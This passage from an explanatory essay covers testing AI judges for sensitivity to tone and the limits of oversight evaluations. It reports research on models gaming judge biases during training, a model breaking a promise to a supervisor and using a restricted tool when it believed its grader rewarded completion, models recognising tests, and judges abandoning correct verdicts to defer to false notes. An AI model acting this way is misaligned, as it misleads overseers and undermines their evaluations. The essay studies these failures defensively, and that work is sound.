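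These tests covered authorship, truth and, with less conclusive results, whether hotel reviews were genuine. None used tone as the cue. A probe for alarm in the incident forecaster would almost certainly succeed, because the calm and alarmed reports contain different words. It would succeed equally well whether the forecaster added 8 points for alarm or none. To find out whether the forecaster's internal representation of tone affects its estimates, a researcher could replace the activations for the alarmed opening sentence with those for the calm one and check whether the estimate falls. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack.

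## What a test result can support in oversight of AI

Companies use AI judges to grade other models' answers, to decide which incident reports a person should read, and to score answers while new models are being trained. Suppose a revised incident forecaster passes the test because the interval for its average tone effect falls inside the equivalence margin. The company then knows that the alarmed wordings it wrote have a small average effect on this model's estimates, under this prompt, for incidents like those in the sample. If the positive controls worked, it also knows that the forecaster responds to the three facts. The pass doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, that the model would resist a false claim of authority, or that no single report could sway it badly.

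### What a pass leaves open

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few cases. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts stated a consequence of the scores, such as retraining or shutting down the model that wrote the responses. On one benchmark, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe without such a statement, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. For each of the benchmark's three clearer kinds of response, the percentage labelled unsafe changed by 1.3 points or less. The average change over all four kinds was 2.8 points, which would fall within a 3-point margin. The 9.8-point drop is the largest of 72 comparisons, so it probably overstates the effect. But all nine comparisons on that benchmark's borderline responses showed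 a drop, averaging 5.9 points.

The company should look at borderline cases separately and check the effect in each incident. If none of 50 incidents shows an effect above 10 points, up to about 6% of similar incidents could still have one, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, the limit falls to about 1%. Deliberately searching for bad cases finds them faster, but the results can't be used to estimate how common they are. Anthropic advises caution about frequency estimates from its own searches for misbehaviour, because those searches were aimed at finding interesting failures.

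Real reports also mix facts and tone in ways that the vignettes do not. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) estimated which qualities of an answer affected a Gemma model's choices when it judged by Claude's constitution. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Gemma may have favoured the sycophancy itself, or the sycophantic answers may have been better in ways that the listed qualities didn't cover. The archive test, which uses real reports in both tones, can distinguish between such explanations, but it can't include reports that would lose facts if an editor removed the emotion. For those, the company can only check whether the forecaster's errors on closed cases differ by tone.

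A pass also stops being valid when the model changes. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training models with written criteria, notes that Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in its main evaluations, is no longer available. The paper also tried different judges during training. The trained models performed about equally well, but one judge rewarded longer responses, so a replacement judge can seem equivalent and still weigh style differently. Fifty base incidents with 16 versions each take only 800 calls, so the company can rerun the whole test after every change of model or prompt.

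A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as a test, then writes its code the way the user prefers. They chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens. A tone test is harder to recognise if the model judges each report in a separate call, because it never sees the calm and alarmed versions side by side. Using real reports also helps.

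Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an AI judge and a human agreed on 47 of 50 reasoning traces. The AI judge works better when asked about this alone. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a judge that scored only test awareness had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 when the same model scored forty qualities in one call. But these checks find only what a model writes down. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments, even though its verdicts had shifted.

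The hardest limit is that a test uses wordings the researcher chose in advance, while a writer with a stake in the verdict can try many and submit whichever does best. Suppose the effects of different wordings average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 wordings would then raise the estimate by about 5.6 points, even though the judge doesn't respond to tone on average. The company can make this kind of search harder by limiting resubmissions and not showing writers their scores. Taking key facts from system logs helps more, because writers can't reword the logs.

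### When the judge supplies training rewards

Training a model against a judge automates the search for answers that score well. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the judge gives extra points for a dramatic tone, using it once produces one wrong score, but training against it makes dramatic answers more common on later prompts, where the judge rewards them again.

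In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a bias they added themselves. They trained a small Qwen model on health questions and gave a bonus to answers containing phrases of blessing. The model began to exploit the bonus within 100 training steps. Training raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bias, but only to 43.2 with it, so the bias removed nearly all the benefit of training. The bonus of 0.5 was large, since the researchers counted any answer scoring above 0.5 as successful. A judge with a milder bias might take much longer to do harm. The model never exploited the same bonus on an instruction-following dataset, perhaps because it rarely wrote blessings there.

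The model generally discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. This pattern comes from only six training runs, but it is worrying for tone because a caring manner and good medical advice often occur together.

Ordinary judges cause similar problems without an added bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini scoring their answers against lists of criteria, and checked progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The training judge's score then kept rising to 72%, while the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that decline to about 16 points, so varying what the judge rewards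 helps but doesn't solve the problem.

These runs didn't isolate tone, but other work suggests that style is among the easiest things to change through training. In *Autorubric* (2026), which also trained a model on an AI judge's scores, the model improved most on style, phrasing and format but still failed to meet some factual criteria. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models' sensitivity to style can lead training to favour familiar phrasing over quality.

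Training a model to avoid one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers while training a small Llama model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. A judge trained to ignore an alarmed tone could start to reward something else, such as certainty.

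Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of cases can distinguish a repair to a judge that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, four different starting models train against the same repaired judge. Everything measurable on the fixed cases is identical, but the four outcomes differ because training leads the models to write different kinds of answer. The researchers recommend briefly optimising a model against the repaired judge, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published repairs they examined reported enough evidence to show success.

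Models can also learn to act on what they believe their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an OpenAI model on invented documents. Some documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership values honesty, and others indicated the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task. A late training checkpoint of o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment didn't involve tone, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could exploit the grader's sensitivity to tone without first finding it by trial and error.

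Passing the vignette test supports using a judge in training much less than it supports using one to screen reports. To use the judge in training, the company also needs to test it on answers from a model optimised against that judge.

### Judges that can inspect the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can be swayed even when they can check the facts themselves. Four models with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Each model judged every case three times without a note and three times with one, and the majority verdict counted. The note always contradicted the model's first verdict, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite.

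| Judge | Correct without a note | Correct verdicts that a false note overturned | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, but also the most deferential. If a false note accompanied every case it would otherwise get right, its accuracy would fall from 76% to 47%, the lowest of the four.

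The judges often had the evidence they needed when they went wrong. In about 70% of the two Claude models' harmful flips, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly but still marked the work as a failure, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment".

The note is a source label, and deferring to an expert who is usually right can be sensible, but the strength of the wording also mattered. In a related task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed run contained. When a note said the run "definitely" had certain errors, it marked 62% of the types it had previously left out, compared with 22% for "possibly". Even a note from a colleague who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten, though some of those verdicts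 would probably have changed on a repeat without a note.

The incident forecaster could have the same problem if it had access to system logs. It might confirm from the logs that nobody opened the folder and still raise its estimate because the reporter was certain of a disaster. A test of how tone affects a judge with tools should therefore leave the tools switched on.

### Remedies and their costs

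Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant wording is the easiest remedy, but it has had mixed results. Brown and colleagues added one line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to distrust any earlier review and reach its own conclusion. Harmful flips fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful corrections also fell, from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every criterion barely reduced harmful flips, to 16%.

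Hwang and colleagues had worse results with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An instruction to evaluate objectively raised flip rates from 22–32% to just over 50%, about what random answers to a two-way choice would produce. Asking for reasons first also raised the rates. A system prompt telling the models to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to rely on their core values, brought the rates down to 21% or 22%. The same text had little effect when it was placed before or after the case instead of in the system prompt.

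Their own method, VALIGN, combines that system prompt with changes to the model's internal activations. It lowered the flip rates to 13%, 18% and 21%, but for one of the models this was only about one percentage point lower than with the prompt alone. It also requires access to the model's internals. The cue benchmark's prompt experiments showed that an intervention aimed at one cue can change how much weight the judge gives to others, so the positive controls have to be run again after any of these remedies.

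A more thorough approach is to extract the facts before judging. One model answers fixed questions about the report, such as whether the folder held customer data, and the forecaster sees only the answers. Tone can then affect the forecast only by distorting an answer, which is easy to check because each question has a correct answer. However, the forecaster doesn't see any facts that the questions don't cover.

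Neutral rewriting keeps more of the report, but it may delete information. "I'm terrified he can still get in" expresses fear, but it also indicates that the intruder may still have access. If a rewriting model removes the whole sentence, the report loses its most urgent fact. Asking the factual questions that readers answered about the vignettes would reveal this loss too.

Averaging over tones means judging a calm and an alarmed version of every report and taking the mean. For the intruder who spent three hours in a folder of blank forms, the original forecaster gave the two versions 43% and 55%, so the average is 49% whichever one the employee wrote. This removes most of the advantage of writing dramatically, but it doubles the number of calls and carries the same risk of deleting facts. It also discards tone when tone would have been informative.

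Companies that control a model's training can train it on matched pairs that should get the same verdict, though this may move the bias elsewhere. Two papers describe milder options. *From Constitutions to Control* builds its reward from named qualities and can forbid a positive weight on an undesirable one, but this doesn't address qualities that nobody listed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the judge model unchanged and revises the judge's written criteria until its verdicts fit known outcomes, which requires resolved cases.

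The company can send a case to a person whenever the calm and alarmed versions get different verdicts. If the eight combinations of facts were equally common, a person would review one report in eight for the original forecaster. Each verdict should come from an average of several calls, because most differences between verdicts from single calls would be noise. This remedy misses cases where both versions get the same wrong verdict.

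Spamann and Kloehn's experiment with federal judges suggests that people are swayed too. A reviewer who reads only the alarmed report may make the same mistake as the forecaster. It is better to show the reviewer the extracted facts first, ask for a provisional decision, and then show the original text. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) similarly recommends that AI judges first rate an answer blind and then report whether further context changes the rating.

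### What to report

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* also asks researchers to report what each judge saw, which judges they used and how they checked the rating scale, but a tone test needs to report more than this.

1. The decision, the standard of relevance, and the dated list that labels each feature as substance, tone or contested.
2. The model version, prompt, settings and dates, along with everything else in the judge's input, such as earlier scores or reviewers' notes.
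3. The number of base incidents and paraphrases, who wrote them, and which combinations the researcher deleted.
4. The effect of every fact and every tone cue in points, with intervals that allow for differences between incidents.
5. The equivalence margin and the reason for it.
6. The effect of tone where the facts are weak or the case is borderline, and the largest effects in single incidents.
7. The change in the share of verdicts at the threshold in use, and how often verdicts change on identical repeats.
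8. Refusals and unusable answers, separately for each tone.
9. Results on real reports, including how many the editor could not rewrite.
10. Any signs that the model recognised the test, and how the researcher looked for them.
11. The use that the result supports, and the changes that would require a new test.

### An acceptance rule for the incident forecaster

The company with 1,600 closed cases wants to use the forecaster to decide which reports a person reads first. Before collecting data, it sets four conditions for 50 base incidents and 400 real reports, each in a calm and an alarmed version.

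- The 90% interval for the average tone effect must lie within 3 points of zero.
- The same interval for reports without exposed data, where the original forecaster relied on tone most, must lie within 5 points of zero.
- Each fact must move the estimate by more than 5 points, judged by the lower end of its 95% interval.
- On the real reports, tone must change the share escalated by less than 5 percentage points, again judged by the 90% interval.

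A forecaster that ignored tone completely would meet the first condition about four times in five, so the rule is strict, but a good forecaster can pass it. The company tests three arrangements, with the invented results below.

| Measure | Original forecaster | Told to ignore tone | Sees only extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tone effect (points) | 8.0 (6.3 to 9.7) | 0.9 (−0.8 to 2.6) | 0.4 (−1.3 to 2.1) |
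| Tone effect without exposed data (points) | 12.0 (10.0 to 14.0) | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.1) | 0.8 (−1.2 to 2.8) |
| Weakest fact, slow containment (points) | 10.0 (7.9 to 12.1) | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) | 11.0 (8.9 to 13.1) |
| Change in share escalated (percentage points) | 15 (12 to 18) | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) | −0.3 (−2.5 to 2.0) |
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The original forecaster fails every condition about tone. The instruction fixes the tone effect, and the forecaster would then pass a test without positive controls. But it now gives too little weight to how long the account stayed open, perhaps because it treats "three agonising hours" as part of the drama it should ignore.

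The arrangement with extracted facts meets all four conditions. Because the form could omit something important, the company also compares forecasts on its closed cases. The Brier score is 0.197 with the form and 0.198 without it, so the form has not made the forecasts less accurate.

The company accepts this arrangement for ranking the reports that people read. Staff still read a random sample of the low-scoring reports, and the company repeats the test whenever the model, the prompt or the form changes. It doesn't accept the forecaster as a source of training rewards, because none of the four conditions tested it against a model learning to raise the scores the forecaster gives.
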